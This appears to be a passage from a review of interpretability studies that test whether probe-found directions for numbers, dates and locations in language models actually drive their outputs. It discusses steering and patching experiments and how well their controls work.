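Heinzerling and Inui tested their PLS components by adding multiples of each to the activations for 100 held-out entities. They measured the Spearman correlation between the size of the edit and the number in the model's answer. On Llama-2-13B, the correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. It was 0.88 for elevation, the property that PLS predicted worst, so a property that is hard to predict can still have a direction that reliably changes the answer.

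The most predictive component was not always the best one for editing. Without an edit, the model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Edits along the first component changed the year with a rank correlation of 0.91, and edits along the fifth with 0.98. The first PLS component is the covariance direction, which ridge regression approaches for very large λ, so the first result also shows that editing along this limiting direction can change an answer.

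A high rank correlation gives little information about the size of the changes. For the German town of Zittau, the smallest increase along the population direction changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and larger increases changed it to 7.5 billion, about the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model tends to output numbers that were common in its training text.

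The edits also changed properties they were not meant to change. On Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. Some overlap is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but this much suggests that some directions encode numerical size in general.

The edits may also have been larger than they appear. The researchers matched the range of each edit to the natural range along its direction, but applied it in five consecutive layers and at up to four tokens. Each layer adds to the activation from the previous layer, so the edits could add up to a shift several times the intended size.

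### Release years: one neuron and a curve

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with text such as "was written in 19". They set the neuron to the same value at every token, then repeated this with other values. This changed the most likely next digit for the one song, one film and one book they show. They used nine other neurons from the same layer as a comparison.

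They also set the same neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. Only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year, and most of the others were the next words of album or song titles. The neuron can influence a date, but this result gives little evidence that dates are its main role. The experiment also tests a neuron that resembles the probe, not the probe's own direction, so it cannot show whether another probe would have found a better direction.

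Modell steered release years along the curve found by the Manifold Probe. The experiment covered 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. For each work, Modell added α·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title, where φ(z) is the point on the curve for a target year z. Modell used targets from 1950 to 2020 at each of the 32 layers. A completion counted as a success if its year was within two years of the target.

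Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Success fell sharply after layer 15, and by layer 20 it was no higher than without steering. Yet ridge regression predicts the release year about as well from the later layers as from the middle ones. By those later layers, the tokens after the title have probably already copied the relevant information from it. A probe can therefore have a high R² at layer 24 even though the model no longer uses the information at that position.

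The size of the intervention weakens this evidence. φ(z) estimates how far a release year normally shifts the activation from its average, so α = 1 would give a shift of normal size, but Modell used α = 100. The completions did follow the targets, which would not happen if the shift had simply disrupted the model, and the model still usually wrote a valid year except when the target was in the 1950s. These results show that the model can use the direction, but a shift a hundred times the normal size doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it.

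### Interventions on locations

Interventions on coordinates give weaker results. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to identify a city's country from the last layer, then altered activations in an earlier layer. In one test, they changed Tokyo's activation so that the probe placed it closer to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, but its answer did not change.

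Chen and colleagues then tested how accurately the model predicted the country's name. Accuracy rose by only 0.0018 when they moved activations so that the probe's output came closer to the true coordinates, and fell to almost zero when they moved activations the other way. They conclude that the model uses the coordinates, and suggest that accuracy rose so little because the model was already close to its best.

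However, the two kinds of push differ greatly in size. With a linear probe, each step towards the truth shrinks the error by a fixed percentage, and each step away increases it by the same percentage. Suppose the probe starts 10 degrees off and each step changes the error by 5%. After the experiment's 80 steps, pushing towards the truth reduces the error to about 0.2 degrees, but pushing away increases it to about 500 degrees, which puts the probe's prediction far outside the range of real latitudes. An activation that unusual could disrupt the model whether or not it uses latitude. Chen and colleagues compared the classifier's results with those from random changes, but did not report such a control for the model's own predictions.

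*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that an edit would be better judged by whether it helps or harms the model's prediction of ordinary text. On this view, true answers to geography questions are the wrong standard because the model was trained only to predict text.

Tehenan and colleagues added directions such as "right" to the last token's activation just before Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about the positions of objects. The answers changed, so the researchers concluded that the model uses its spatial representation. But an edit so close to the output could make the word "right" more likely without changing the model's representation of where the objects are.

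Researchers can also test whether a model uses particular information without training a probe. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) swaps activations between prompts that describe a place as "near" another and prompts that give the distance in miles. Replacing the activation for the number in early layers had a strong effect, and replacing those for "miles from" had a weaker, more spread-out effect. This method helps locate the relevant information but does not identify a direction for distance.

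The most detailed evidence comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which studied a specialised transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Difference-of-means directions identified the current intersection better than linear probes did. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers changed the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move then reached the destination in at least one trial.

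They also found a plane in the activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they changed the activations in this plane to encode a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over 12 moves with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. Removing the plane left the moves legal but made the model much worse at reaching distant destinations. These results show that the plane can control the route and that the model normally depends on it. They do not show that the model uses latitude and longitude, because a model that knew only the current intersection and the direction of travel could behave the same way.

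### What a successful intervention can show

A successful intervention shows that a particular change at a particular layer and token affects the output, but the model may not normally make that change. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work warning that unnatural activations can trigger pathways the model never uses. They copy only values along the tested direction that occur for real people, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

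Suppose one coordinate is −1 for people born early and +1 for people born late, and the model ignores it. Another coordinate is always 0, but the output would change if it moved. Now swap along the diagonal between the two coordinates:

| | Ignored coordinate | Coordinate that affects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Base person | −1 | 0 |
| Source person | +1 | 0 |
| Base person after the swap | 0 | 1 |

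The output changes even though neither coordinate normally carries the birth year to it. DAS could choose this diagonal because it is trained to find directions that change the output. Ridge regression would not, because it gives no weight to a coordinate that never varies. The small angle between the ridge and DAS directions for birth year is therefore some evidence against this error.

Researchers usually control for the size of a push by also pushing in random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which changes the language a model writes in, compares each push with random ones of the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steers the correctness of answers along a PLS direction, in steps based on 5% of the average activation's length. On Qwen2-7B, a random direction lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, which was not significant.

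A random-direction control can be too easy to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so shifting activations along it barely changes them along a direction the model uses. A direction that predicts a different property and has similar variance is a stricter comparison. Heinzerling and Inui measured side effects, which serve as this kind of comparison, and found that they were large.

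A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the model may store the same fact at other tokens, or later layers may compensate for the edit. This is why Heinzerling and Inui changed several layers at once. The failure of OLS on birth years is more informative, because interventions with ridge regression and DAS changed the output at the same layer and token.
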